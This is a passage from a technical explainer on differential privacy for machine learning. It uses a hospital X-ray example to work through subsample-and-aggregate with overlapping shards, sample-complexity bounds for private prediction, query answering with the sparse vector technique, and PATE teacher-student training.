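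For numerical results, the mechanism computes, for each possible value $y$, how many records the hospital would have to discard to eliminate every result above $y$. This number falls as $y$ rises, and the mechanism privately searches for the value of $y$ where it nears zero. The published value lies between the smallest and largest results. The required $t$ grows extremely slowly with the number of possible values, but as far as Steinke and Steinke know, nobody has implemented the complicated algorithms that achieve this. A simpler version uses a noisy binary search, and its $t$ grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of possible values.

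Diagnoses have no natural order, so the guarantee is less useful for them. If the hospital codes pneumonia as 1, asthma as 2 and tuberculosis as 3, and the runs split between pneumonia and tuberculosis, the mechanism may publish asthma.

### An example with 30 corrupted records

Suppose the hospital has 60,000 records and wants to tolerate $t = 30$ corrupted ones. With disjoint shards, it needs 31 runs on about 1,935 records each.

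The hospital can instead divide the data into 32 parts and train on every pair of parts. This takes $32 \times 31/2 = 496$ runs, each on a sixteenth of the data, or 3,750 records. Thirty corrupted records can spoil at most 30 parts, so at least two parts stay clean, and at least one run uses only clean parts. The hospital can go further by combining three or four parts at a time. The last column of the table gives the total number of records processed when every run makes one pass over its training set, as a multiple of the size of the whole dataset.

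| Each run trains on | Runs | Records per run | Total training work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 31 parts | 31 | 1,935 | 1 |
| 2 of 32 parts | 496 | 3,750 | 31 |
| 3 of 33 parts | 5,456 | 5,455 | 496 |
| 4 of 34 parts | 46,376 | 7,059 | 5,456 |
| Half of the data | at least 1.1 billion | 30,000 | at least 540 million |
| All but 30 records | $8 \times 10^{110}$ | 59,970 | $8 \times 10^{110}$ |

Training on half of the data takes so many runs because a group of 30,000 left-out records contains fewer than one in $2^{30}$ of all possible sets of 30 records. A covering design therefore needs more than $2^{30}$ groups, or about 1.1 billion. The standard upper bound on the number needed, which comes from choosing groups at random, is about 250 billion.

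The learning procedure determines whether nearly twice the data per run is worth 31 times the computation. The gain is largest when a procedure fails completely below a certain amount of data. Steinke and Steinke give the example of learning parities, where each record is a random string of $d$ bits, labeled by whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. Slightly more than $d$ records are enough to find the positions, but with ten too few, a learner can hardly do better than guessing. Subsample-and-aggregate needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ records. With $\varepsilon = 1/\log d$ and $\delta = d^{-10}$, overlapping training sets reduce that to the order of $d$, using $d^{O(\log d)}$ runs.

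In other cases the guarantee barely improves. When Steinke and Steinke applied their method to finding the maximum of uniformly distributed numbers, the guaranteed accuracy was nearly the same for most values of $m$. Larger training sets make each run more accurate, but they also require more runs, any of which could go wrong.

Overlapping sets can also make the method less tolerant of disagreement. If the correct answer is "healthy", 16 of the runs on 31 disjoint shards must be wrong for the count to pass the halfway mark of 15.5. With pairs, 16 wrong runs out of 496 are enough if no two of them share a part, because the hospital would have to discard a separate record for each. If the correct answer is "ill", the method with pairs is much more tolerant. The count falls below halfway only if every pair drawn from a group of 17 parts gives the wrong answer, which takes at least 136 wrong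 runs.

Combining the results can also take a lot of computation. For pairs, the hospital has to find the smallest set of parts that includes at least one part from every run that returned "ill". This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. With 32 parts, a computer can try all 4.3 billion combinations. For larger designs, Brown and colleagues put the running time at around $n^{(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\delta)}$, even when the number of runs is far smaller. The hospital trains the networks only once but has to repeat the search for every label it wants.

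The hospital may be able to avoid this, because it chooses the training sets and could pick a design that makes the search easy. Steinke and Steinke leave finding such a design as an open problem. Privacy doesn't depend on the design, so if randomly chosen groups fail to cover some set of $t$ records, only accuracy suffers.

### A lower bound for every black-box method

Steinke and Steinke also proved that no black-box method can do much better. Their argument uses a procedure that returns the right answer if every record in its training set is genuine, and a useless default answer otherwise. It considers a method that outputs the right answer with probability at least $\tfrac12$ on a dataset of $n$ genuine records.

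Suppose we replace $t$ randomly chosen records with fakes that the method can't recognise. A run on $n-m$ records returns the right answer only if all $t$ fakes are among the $m$ records it leaves out. The probability of this is at most $\binom{m}{t}/\binom{n}{t}$, so the probability that at least one of $k$ runs returns the right answer is at most $k$ times that.

Group privacy requires the method to succeed more often than this if $k$ is small. Replacing $t$ records means removing $t$ and adding $t$, which is $2t$ single-record changes. The method must therefore still output the right answer with probability at least about $\tfrac12 e^{-2t\varepsilon}$. Unless it guesses, it can do so only if one of its runs returned that answer. For $r$ possible results, this gives

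$$k \ge \frac{\binom{n}{t}}{\binom{m}{t}}\left(\frac12 e^{-2t\varepsilon} - \frac{\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} - \frac{1}{r-1}\right).$$

The last term accounts for lucky guesses. The inequality holds for every $t$ up to $m$, so the strongest bound comes from the $t$ that maximizes the right-hand side.

The fraction in front is also the standard lower bound on the size of a covering design. When every run uses half of the data, it is slightly more than $2^t$, hence the $2^{30}$ in the example. But the $t$ that gives the best lower bound is smaller than the $t$ the method needs, by a constant factor that the summary formulas omit. Since $t$ is in the exponent, this makes a large difference to the number of runs. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and 1,000 possible labels, the inequality requires about 270,000 runs on half of the data. For ten labels it requires only three, and for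 two labels it gives no useful bound, because a coin flip is already right half the time.

Requiring greater reliability strengthens the bound when there are few labels. Brown and colleagues later proved a bound for methods that fail with probability at most $\beta$, in which $t$ is of order $(1/\varepsilon)\log\min(r/\beta,\, \varepsilon/\delta)$. It therefore grows as $\beta$ shrinks, even if $r$ is only two. They don't give the constant's value, so their bound doesn't determine how many runs a hospital would need either.

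Both bounds concern the worst case. One fake record ruins the procedure in Steinke and Steinke's proof, but Knolle and colleagues found that a patient's entire history usually has little effect on a medical model's predictions. A black-box method can't exploit this stability because it must also work for procedures as fragile as the one in the proof.

### Monotone statistics

For some quantities, both the runs and the final step can be efficient. In May 2026, Brown and colleagues gave such a method for monotone statistics, which never decrease when a record is added to the dataset. An example is the smallest total squared error that any linear model can achieve on the data, since an extra record cannot reduce it.

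Their algorithm draws many random subsets, keeping each record with probability $p$, and computes the statistic on each. If the statistic is at most some value $\ell$ on a subset that contains a particular patient, it is also at most $\ell$ on the same subset without the patient, because the statistic is monotone. Changing this patient's record therefore changes the probability of a result at or below $\ell$ by at most a factor of $1/(1-p)$.

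The algorithm then lists $\tau$ quantiles of the results, where $\tau$ is of order $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\delta)$. Each quantile level is slightly more than $1/(1-p)$ times the one before, so changing one record moves the list by at most one position. The algorithm can therefore privately pick a value near the middle of the list with little noise. The lowest quantile is the hardest to estimate because its level is about $e^{-p\tau}$, which requires at least $e^{p\tau}$ random subsets.

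Since each subset contains about $pn$ records and has to be large enough for ordinary estimation, the total requirement is $n = N/p$. Writing $s = p\tau$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{N}{s}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}, \qquad \text{running time} \approx e^{O(s)}.$$

Reducing the data by a factor of $s$ therefore multiplies the running time by about $e^s$, ignoring a constant in the exponent. If that constant were one, using five times less data would take about 150 times the computation. In the proof the constant is four, so the multiplier is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Brown and colleagues also showed that the computation must grow exponentially in $s$, even for methods that are private only for monotone statistics.

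A network's predicted label is not monotone in its training data. Suppose a classifier codes "healthy" as 0 and "ill" as 1, and gives an X-ray the most common diagnosis among similar X-rays in its training set. If two similar patients were ill and one was healthy, it predicts 1. Adding two more healthy patients lowers the prediction to 0. If the codes are swapped, adding ill patients can lower it instead. A classifier with a monotone label could never return to 0 after predicting 1, no matter how much data was added. Any useful network can change its prediction in both directions, so this result doesn't cover it.

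Brown and colleagues handle one quantity that isn't monotone, a single coefficient in a regression. They fix the coefficient at each of several candidate values, privately estimate the smallest achievable loss for each, and choose the candidate with the lowest estimate. But this requires finding the minimum loss, or coming within a known small distance of it, which training a deep network doesn't guarantee.

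### Results with many coordinates

Steinke and Steinke, and Brown and colleagues, consider only results that are single numbers. *Private Evaluation of High-Dimensional Functions* (Afzali, Ashtiani and Smith, 2026) extends black-box methods to vectors, such as a model's parameters. Treating each coordinate separately can give bad answers. If half of the data points are at $(0,0)$ and half are at $(1,1)$, choosing each coordinate separately could produce $(0,1)$, which is far from all the data. With high probability, the paper's method returns a weighted average of the vectors that the procedure produces on subsets with a few records removed. In this example, that average lies on the line between the two groups.

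Like Sens-o-Matic, the method adds to the number of records needed instead of multiplying it. But for $d$ coordinates, the added number grows like $d^{2.5}\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$, or like $d^3$ when $\delta = 0$. For a model with only 1,000 parameters, at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, it is over 400 million, ignoring constants. The method may also have to run the procedure on every subset that leaves out up to that many records.

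Even with unlimited data and computing power, the guarantee would be of little use for a network's weights. If two networks have their internal units in different orders, a network with a weighted average of their weights may compute something quite different from either.

### When each run trains a network

Suppose training time is proportional to the number of records, and training one network on all 60,000 takes an hour. With $t = 30$, training the networks on disjoint shards takes an hour in total. Training them on pairs of shards takes 31 hours, on combinations of three almost three weeks, and on combinations of four over seven months, though the hospital could divide the work among many machines. Training every network on half of the data would take more than 60,000 years. In practice, extra computation might therefore give each network two to four times as much data as a single shard,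 but removing the data penalty of privacy entirely would take about 31 times as much.

A stronger privacy guarantee makes this worse. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with two labels and the same 1% error, $t$ rises to 78. Training on pairs then takes 3,160 runs, each on a fortieth of the data.

To do substantially better, a method has to use some fact about the training procedure that its privacy proof can rely on. An unproved claim isn't enough. Linder and colleagues also consider an analyst who states how much one record can change the result. If the statement is true, their method adds about as little noise as possible. But the data must stay private even if the statement is false, so the lower bound on the number of runs still applies.

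The bound doesn't apply to methods with a proven limit on each record's influence. DP-SGD has such a limit because it clips every gradient, so it can train a single network on all the data. Detailed knowledge of the task can also help. For the mean of normally distributed data with standard deviation $\sigma$, Steinke and Steinke's method has an error of order $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$ with training sets of half the data. The best methods designed for means achieve $\sigma/\sqrt{n} + \sigma/(\varepsilon n)$ without an exponential number of runs. With 10,000 records and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their error is about 0.011 standard deviations instead of 0.032, ignoring constants.

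Another option is to start from a robust training procedure, one whose results stay accurate when someone corrupts a limited number of records. Asi and colleagues show how to make any such procedure private. Their method computes how many records must change to produce each possible result, and favours results that need few changes. This avoids multiplying the data requirement when the result has few coordinates. However, the number of corrupted records the procedure must tolerate grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, and the search over altered datasets is generally intractable.

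An efficient test of stability would remove the need for that search. According to Afzali and colleagues, Rubinstein and coauthors developed an efficient method of this kind for vectors and applied it to linear regression. Their method requires a test which certifies that deleting records changes the result only slightly, and the test's chance of passing must not drop sharply when one record is removed. Finding such a test would be the hard part for deep networks. A hospital that wants only predictions can also use assumptions about the class of predictors, which lead to different bounds on the data it needs.

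## How many examples private prediction needs

A hospital can keep its model hidden and only answer questions about individual patients, but this doesn't by itself protect the training data. Shokri and colleagues ran their attacks through prediction services of this kind. Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, therefore applied differential privacy to the answers. They call an algorithm $M$ an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private prediction algorithm if, for every input $x$, the label $M(S, x)$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private with respect to the training data $S$. The guarantee covers a single query, such as one X-ray, and each further query adds to the privacy loss.

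Private prediction is easier than publishing a private model, because anyone who has such a model can label as many X-rays as they like. Dwork and Feldman assume that the hospital is looking for a rule from a known class, whereas in the black-box setting a method has to work for any procedure. The number of records the hospital needs depends on how flexible that class is.

### VC dimension and two kinds of task

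Suppose every rule labels each input 0 or 1. A class of rules shatters a set of inputs if it contains a rule for every possible way of labelling them. The VC dimension $d$, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the rules that label a patient ill when a blood reading exceeds some threshold have $d = 1$. They can give either label to any one reading, but no threshold labels the lower of two readings ill and the higher one healthy. Rules that label a patient ill when the reading falls within some range have $d = 2$. Linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of $p$ measurements with a threshold, have $d = p + 1$.

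Learning theory distinguishes two settings. In the realizable setting, some rule in the class is always right, and the hospital wants an error rate of at most $\alpha$. In the agnostic setting, every rule may make mistakes, and the hospital wants an error rate at most $\alpha$ above that of the best rule, where $\alpha$ is called the excess error.

Without privacy, the realizable setting takes about $d/\alpha$ records and the agnostic setting about $d/\alpha^2$. In the realizable setting, some rule is perfect, so one mistake is enough to eliminate a rule, and a rule with error rate $\alpha$ makes a mistake about once in $1/\alpha$ records. In the agnostic setting, the hospital may have to tell a rule with 10% errors from one with 15%. Its estimate of an error rate from $n$ records is off by around $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it needs about $1/\alpha^2$ records to see a difference of $\alpha$. For $d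 = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the two settings take 2,000 and 40,000 records, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### When some rule is perfect

Dwork and Feldman's method for the realizable setting is subsample-and-aggregate with $r$ shards and a soft vote. If $c_1$ of the models label the X-ray 1 and $c_0$ label it 0, the hospital publishes the label 1 with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon(c_1 - c_0)/2}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon(c_1 - c_0)/2}}$$

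and the label 0 otherwise. One record can change only one model, which changes $c_1 - c_0$ by at most 2. The probability of either label then changes by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the answer is private with $\delta = 0$.

The vote is accurate because models that are nearly always right must nearly always agree. Suppose each model has an error rate of at most $\alpha/4$, which is 1.25% for $\alpha = 0.05$. On average over all inputs, at most 1.25% of the models are wrong. A third or more of them can therefore be wrong on at most 3.75% of inputs, even if their mistakes coincide as badly as possible. On every other input, the right label leads by at least $r/3$ votes, and the soft vote picks the wrong one with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon r/6}$. To bring this down to the remaining 1.25%, the hospital needs

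$$r = \frac{6}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{4}{\alpha}$$

models, or 263 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 27 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Each needs about $d/\alpha$ records, so the total is of order $d/(\varepsilon\alpha)$, leaving out logarithms.

For $d = 100$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that expression gives 20,000 records, ten times as many as without privacy. But it leaves out a lot. If ordinary learning took exactly $d/\alpha$ records, a model with an error rate of 1.25% would need 8,000, and training 263 such models on separate records would take 2.1 million.

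Dwork and Feldman also proved that every private prediction algorithm needs at least $d/(32\varepsilon\alpha)$ records on some distribution, once $d$ is large enough. Their proof starts with $\alpha = 1/4$ and $d$ equally common inputs that the class shatters, so knowing the label of one doesn't help predict the others. With $d/(8\varepsilon)$ records, each input appears $1/(8\varepsilon)$ times on average. If an input appears at most $1/(4\varepsilon)$ times, group privacy implies that flipping its label in all of those records changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of $e^{1/4}$, or about 1.28, plus a small term for $\delta$. But the flipped dataset is just as plausible as the original, and its correct answer is the opposite. An algorithm that is right two thirds of the time on both would have to change the probability of an answer from two thirds to one third, which is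 more than privacy allows.

For smaller $\alpha$, they make one uninformative input so common that only a fraction $4\alpha$ of the records is useful, which multiplies the number of records required by $1/(4\alpha)$.

The bound applies to every private method, including DP-SGD and others that train one model on all the data. In the realizable setting, splitting the data into shards is therefore close to optimal in the worst case, at least in how the number of records required grows with $d$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\alpha$. The constants are much further apart. In the example, the lower bound is only 625 records, compared with 2.1 million for the vote. The bound does not contradict Sens-o-Matic, because Sens-o-Matic needs answers that barely change when many records are removed, while each answer in the proof depends on a handful of records.

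### Why publishing the model costs more

Publishing a model is much harder than voting on labels, and the number of records it needs depends on the Littlestone dimension $L$. *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* (Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2026) reports that Moran and Yan recently reduced the general requirement to about $L \log L$ records at fixed accuracy and privacy, far below the doubly exponential bound of Bun and colleagues. For every $L \ge 4$, the paper also constructs a class with a VC dimension of 2 that needs on the order of $L \log L$ records, which disproves several researchers' conjecture that classes with a small VC dimension need far fewer.

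A single private prediction for the same classes needs about $2/(\varepsilon\alpha)$ records, regardless of $L$. Thresholds on real numbers have $d = 1$ and infinite $L$, so a modest dataset is enough to classify one blood reading privately, even though no private learner exists for the threshold itself.

### When no rule is perfect

In the agnostic setting, good models can disagree. If the best model is wrong about 10% of patients, another can be wrong about a different 10%, and the two then disagree on 20% of patients. If training on different shards produces different models of similar quality, they will disagree on such patients however large the shards are.

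A majority vote can be less accurate than the models that vote. *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a class of three rules and four equally common inputs, all with the true label 1.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Rule B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Rule C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
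| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% |

The rules are equally good, so the model trained on each shard uses one of them at random. About two thirds of the models then give the wrong label on inputs 2, 3 and 4, and adding more shards makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. Voting can also greatly reduce errors. If each of 250 models independently has a 60% chance of being right on every input, their majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time.

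Dwork and Feldman avoid the bad case by drawing the answer at random. They add Laplace noise to the share of models that vote 1, then publish the label 1 with the resulting probability. Without the noise, the error rate of this answer equals the average error rate of the models, which is 50% in the example.

The method needs many records because of the noise. In the realizable setting, the noise only had to be smaller than a lead of a third of the votes. Here it directly changes the probability of the answer, so it has to be smaller than $\alpha$. For an average over $r$ shards, the noise has size $1/(r\varepsilon)$, so the hospital needs about $1/(\varepsilon\alpha)$ shards. With $d/\alpha^2$ records in each, the total is $d/(\varepsilon\alpha^3)$. For $d = 100$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 200 shards of 40,000 records each, or 8 million records.

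Dwork and Feldman show that for some classes, such as thresholds, a hospital can use fewer records without shards. To label a blood reading, their algorithm goes through all patients with lower readings in increasing order. It starts with a probability of one half, raises it by a factor of about $e^{\varepsilon}$ for each patient labelled 1, and lowers it by the same factor for each patient labelled 0, keeping it between $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$. It then answers 1 with the final probability. This takes $12\ln(2/\alpha)/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ records, about 8,900 in the example, to achieve an average error rate of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the best rule's error plus $\alpha$.

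### Choosing one rule instead of averaging many

Dagan and Feldman (2020), in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, reduced the requirement for every class by a factor of $1/\alpha$. Their algorithm draws a small random sample of the records and lists one rule for each way the class can label that sample. It then picks a rule from the list using the exponential mechanism, which chooses each candidate with a probability that falls exponentially as its number of errors on the data grows. It applies the chosen rule to the query and flips the answer with probability $\alpha$.

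Before the flip, one record can change the probability of an answer by at most about $\varepsilon\alpha$. That isn't yet private, because a change from zero to $\varepsilon\alpha$ is an infinite factor. After the flip, both labels have a probability of at least $\alpha$, so the change is at most a factor of $(\alpha + \varepsilon\alpha)/\alpha = 1 + \varepsilon$, which is below $e^{\varepsilon}$. The sample needs about $d/\alpha$ records to represent the class well, but it can only be a share $\varepsilon\alpha$ of the data, or a single record would influence the list too often. The total number of records needed is therefore about $d/(\varepsilon\alpha^2)$, or 400,000 in the example.

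Dagan and Feldman also gave an algorithm that needs $d^2/(\varepsilon\alpha) + d/\alpha^2$ records. It is better only when $\alpha$ is below $1/d$, and in the example it needs about 2 million records. The known lower bound was $d/(\varepsilon\alpha) + d/\alpha^2$, which left open whether the factor $d^2$ was necessary.

In October 2025, Li, Wang and Ye showed that it isn't (*Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*). They turn an agnostic problem into a realizable one by replacing the labels, an idea from Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer.

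1. Draw a random sample $A$ that contains a share $\varepsilon$ of the records, and call the rest $B$.
2. List one rule for every way in which the class can label the inputs in $A$.
3. Pick a rule $h$ from the list with the exponential mechanism, favouring rules with a low score.
4. Replace the labels in $A$ with those that $h$ gives. Now $h$ is a perfect rule for $A$.
5. Split $A$ into shards and answer the query with Dwork and Feldman's soft vote at $\varepsilon = 1$.

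The models in step 5 learn to imitate $h$, so the answer is nearly as good as $h$. The older version evaluated the candidates on $A$ alone, and measuring error rates to within $\alpha$ takes $d/\alpha^2$ records. Since $A$ is only a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, the total was again $d/(\varepsilon\alpha^2)$. The new version uses $B$ as well as $A$ to evaluate the candidates, so $A$ needs only about $d/\alpha$ records.

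The difficulty is to do this privately. If the score of $h$ were simply its error rate on $B$, replacing one record in $A$ could put a different rule on the list, one that matches the old rule on the rest of $A$ but disagrees with it everywhere on $B$. The score could then jump by almost 1. Li and colleagues use

$$\text{score}(h) = \min_{f}\,\big[\text{disagreement of } h \text{ and } f \text{ on } A \;+\; \text{error of } f \text{ on } B\big],$$

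where $f$ can be any rule in the class. A rule gets a good score if some accurate rule behaves almost the same way on $A$. Two candidates that match on the rest of $A$ now have nearly equal scores, because any $f$ that suits one suits the other almost as well.

If a patient's record is in $B$, it can only affect the choice of $h$, and the exponential mechanism limits that effect to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. If the record is in $A$, the limit is a larger constant factor, but the record is in $A$ only with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaged over both cases, the privacy guarantee is of order $\varepsilon$.

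The total is $d/(\varepsilon\alpha) + d/\alpha^2$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithms. The table compares the methods for $d = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, again without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Records needed | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | $d/\alpha^2$ | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Averaging over shards (Dwork and Feldman) | $d/(\varepsilon\alpha^3)$ | 8,000,000 | 800,000 |
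| Choosing a rule, then flipping (Dagan and Feldman) | $d/(\varepsilon\alpha^2)$ | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| Replacing the labels (Li and colleagues) | $d/(\varepsilon\alpha) + d/\alpha^2$ | 60,000 | 42,000 |

In the last row, privacy at most doubles the number of examples needed, as long as $\varepsilon$ is at least $\alpha$. The factor of $1/\varepsilon$ still applies, but only to the smaller, realizable part of that number.

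No hospital could run this method as described, though. With 60,000 records, the sample $A$ has 6,000, and a class with $d = 100$ may label them in up to about $10^{221}$ ways, and the list needs a candidate for each. Averaging over shards needs far more data, but it works with any ordinary training program.

### Answering many queries

These bounds are all for one label. If the hospital divides its privacy budget equally among $T$ queries, composition means it needs about $\sqrt{T}$ times as many shards. Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta reduced this increase in *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* by using the privacy budget mainly on contested queries, which they call unstable.

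For each query, their method measures how far the leading label is from losing its lead. It adds noise to this distance and uses the sparse vector technique to compare the result with a noisy threshold. If the noisy distance is above the threshold, the method publishes the leading label exactly. Otherwise it publishes no label, counts the query as unstable and draws new noise for the threshold. It stops after a preset number $u$ of unstable queries.

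Stable queries use almost none of the privacy budget because they share the noise on the threshold. One patient's data can move every distance slightly closer to the threshold, but lowering the threshold slightly offsets all of these changes at once. This protection lasts only until the next unstable query, so the noise grows with $\sqrt{u}$ and only logarithmically with $T$.

In the realizable setting, accurate models keep $u$ small. If each model makes at most 50 mistakes on 1,000 queries, a third or more of the models can be wrong on at most 150 of them. In general $u$ is about $3\alpha T$, and the requirement becomes

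$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon\alpha}\max\!\big(1, \sqrt{\alpha T}\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the first 20 queries need no more data than one query does, and a thousand queries multiply the requirement by 7 instead of 32. But with its constants included, the formula gives 11,450 shards at $\varepsilon = 1$ if only one of the 1,000 queries is unstable, and about 172,000 if 150 are.

In the agnostic setting, Bassily and colleagues guarantee an error of at most roughly three times that of the best rule, so if that rule is wrong 10% of the time, the answers may be wrong 30% of the time. Nandi and Bassily (2019), in *Privately Answering Classification Queries in the Agnostic PAC Model*, removed this factor by replacing the labels before splitting the data. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, their method can answer about $1/\alpha^3$ queries, or 8,000 at $\alpha = 0.05$, with about as many records as ordinary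 learning needs. But its list of candidate rules is as impractical as the one above.

These results assume that queries come from the same distribution as the training data. An attacker could send only borderline cases and exhaust the budget for unstable queries. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) limits the number of unstable queries an attacker can cause. Whenever a query is unstable, the method answers at random and discards all rules that disagree with the answer. Half of the time, this eliminates at least half of the remaining ways to label the attacker's queries. There are at most about $T^d$ ways initially, so all remaining rules agree after around $d \log T$ unstable queries.

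The new bound is $d^{3.5}\log^{3.5} T$ records for $T$ queries, compared with $d\sqrt{T}$ for plain composition. For $d = 100$, ignoring constants, the new bound is lower only beyond about $10^{22}$ queries. It also assumes that the attacker fixes all queries in advance. For attackers who choose queries based on earlier answers, Yan has a comparable result only for linear rules.

### Training a student

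A hospital can avoid answering queries indefinitely by publishing a student, a new model trained on a limited number of public inputs labeled by the vote.

The number of private records required depends on how many public inputs the student needs. Bassily and colleagues use about $T = d/\alpha^2$ public inputs, which by the formula above requires $d^{3/2}/(\varepsilon\alpha^{3/2})$ private records. Liu and colleagues noticed that when the models nearly always agree with one good rule, their labels are nearly realizable for the student. The student then needs only about $d/\alpha$ inputs, and the private requirement falls to $d^{3/2}/(\varepsilon\alpha)$. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first analysis gives about 890,000 private records and 40,000 public inputs, and the second gives 200,000 and 2,000. Under the second analysis, a complete model needs $\sqrt{d}$, or ten, times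 as much private data as a single label.

This doesn't contradict Stemmer and Tsfadia's lower bound, because the student learns from public inputs. As Liu and colleagues report, Alon and coauthors proved that a class is either privately learnable without public inputs or needs at least on the order of $d/\alpha$ of them.

Liu and colleagues also extended the theory to cases where no rule predicts every label correctly. Suppose the labels are noisy, so the best rule predicts each one correctly with probability 60%. Models trained on large enough shards will still agree with that rule on most inputs, even though they often disagree with the recorded labels. The number of examples needed then grows in the same way as in the realizable setting. But if several different rules are equally good, as in the example with three rules, the student may never become as accurate as the best of them, no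 matter how much data the hospital has.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every vote instead of using the sparse vector technique. The sparse vector technique had the better guarantee for large datasets, but the simpler Gaussian method performed better on real datasets of about 8,000 to 72,000 records.

### What deep networks do not satisfy

A network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of weights. For a million weights and $\alpha = 0.05$, the formulas give 20 million records in the realizable setting and 400 million in the agnostic one, even without privacy. Networks of that size often learn well from far fewer records, so VC dimension greatly overstates how much data a shard needs.

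Most of the theorems also assume that training finds the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training data, which isn't guaranteed for a network. Liu and colleagues rely on this assumption when they analyse how the student learns from labels chosen by the sparse vector technique. They avoid it in a variant where the student selects which inputs to have labelled and Gaussian noise is added to the models' votes, but that variant still requires each network to learn as reliably as the theory assumes.

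The realizable setting is rarely a good description either. Nandi and Bassily point out that even leading networks of the time had error rates of 5% or 10% on some benchmarks. In Liu and colleagues' restatement of the original agnostic guarantee, the student's error can be 13 times that of the best rule, so the guarantee is not useful once the best rule is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

The accuracy results for students assume that public and private inputs come from the same distribution. If a hospital uses public X-rays from other scanners or a different population, its models may disagree more often or agree on the wrong label.

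None of these assumptions affects privacy, but accuracy depends on wide agreement among the models. Liu and colleagues found such agreement for linear models on census data. For networks trained on small shards, the theory doesn't predict how often they agree, so a hospital would have to train them to find out.

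## PATE: noisy teacher votes that label data for a student

PATE makes no assumptions about VC dimension or about how well training works, so a hospital can use it with any network. Papernot and colleagues built on a 2016 method by Hamm, Cao and Belkin, in which models trained on separate data were also used to train a student. Its guarantee held only for a restricted class of students, in effect logistic regression. PATE reveals only the winning label for a limited number of inputs, and its guarantee holds for any student.

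### From private records to a published network

Suppose the hospital wants to publish a network that sorts chest X-rays into ten diagnoses.

1. It splits its patients at random into $k$ shards.
2. It trains one network, called a teacher, on each shard. Training is ordinary and involves no noise.
3. It collects public X-rays without labels and shows $T$ of them to every teacher. Each of these is a query.
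4. For each query, it counts the teachers' votes. Let $n_j$ be the number of votes for diagnosis $j$.
5. It adds independent noise to every count and releases only the diagnosis with the largest noisy count.
6. It trains the student on the public X-rays, using the $T$ released labels, and publishes the student.

In the original version, the noise in step 5 comes from a Laplace distribution of scale $1/\gamma$, so the released label is

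$$\arg\max_j\,\{\,n_j + \text{Lap}(1/\gamma)\,\}.$$

The main experiments used 250 teachers and $\gamma = 0.05$, so the noise had scale 20. The tasks were to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and house numbers in street photographs (SVHN).

### Why PATE needs a student

The hospital could skip step 6 and let the teachers answer doctors' questions directly. But every answer weakens the privacy guarantee. If the hospital sets the noise for a total of 1,000 answers, a department with 200 X-rays a day reaches that limit in five days.

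Publishing the teachers wouldn't protect privacy either, because they were trained without noise and their weights may contain memorised records. The noise is added only to their votes, so it doesn't hide anything in the weights.

A student avoids both problems, because only the $T$ labels use up the hospital's privacy budget. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) compared using a student with answering directly on five small tables of data, with a pretrained model for tables as every teacher. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the average score was 71.2% with a student and 61.3% with direct answers, where guessing scores 50%. But the student's results for the individual tables average only about 64%, so its real advantage may be smaller.

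### The noisy maximum

The list of diagnoses is public, so PATE doesn't need the threshold that the stable histogram uses, and with Laplace noise a single answer has $\delta = 0$. However, this version always releases a label, even when the teachers are split. It then picks one of the leading diagnoses more or less at random, in cases where the stable histogram would often publish nothing.

A correct label still requires a large vote gap, the difference in votes between the most popular diagnosis and the runner-up. For a gap of $g$ votes, the probability that noise lifts one particular rival above the winner is

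$$\frac{2+\gamma g}{4e^{\gamma g}}.$$

With ten diagnoses, the leading one has nine rivals, and at $\gamma = 0.05$ a gap of about 154 votes keeps the total chance of an error below 1%. Halving $\gamma$ doubles the required gap to about 307, so the number of teachers has to grow like $1/\varepsilon$, as it does for the stable histogram. In Papernot and colleagues' experiments, the average gap stayed above 60% of the teachers, or 150 votes out of 250, which was just about enough for the noise at $\gamma = 0.05$.

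### The cost of each Laplace answer

As with the stable histogram, one patient can change two counts by one each. With noise of scale $1/\gamma$, each change adds up to $\gamma$ to the privacy loss, so a query's privacy loss is at most $2\gamma$, however many diagnoses there are.

At $\gamma = 0.05$, each query has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the same value as in the earlier composition example, so the total is about 5.8 for 100 queries and 26 for 1,000. Even the smaller total allows an attacker's odds to change by a factor of about 330. These worst-case figures hold for any votes. Papernot and colleagues report much lower totals because a query adds less to the total under their accounting when the teachers agree.

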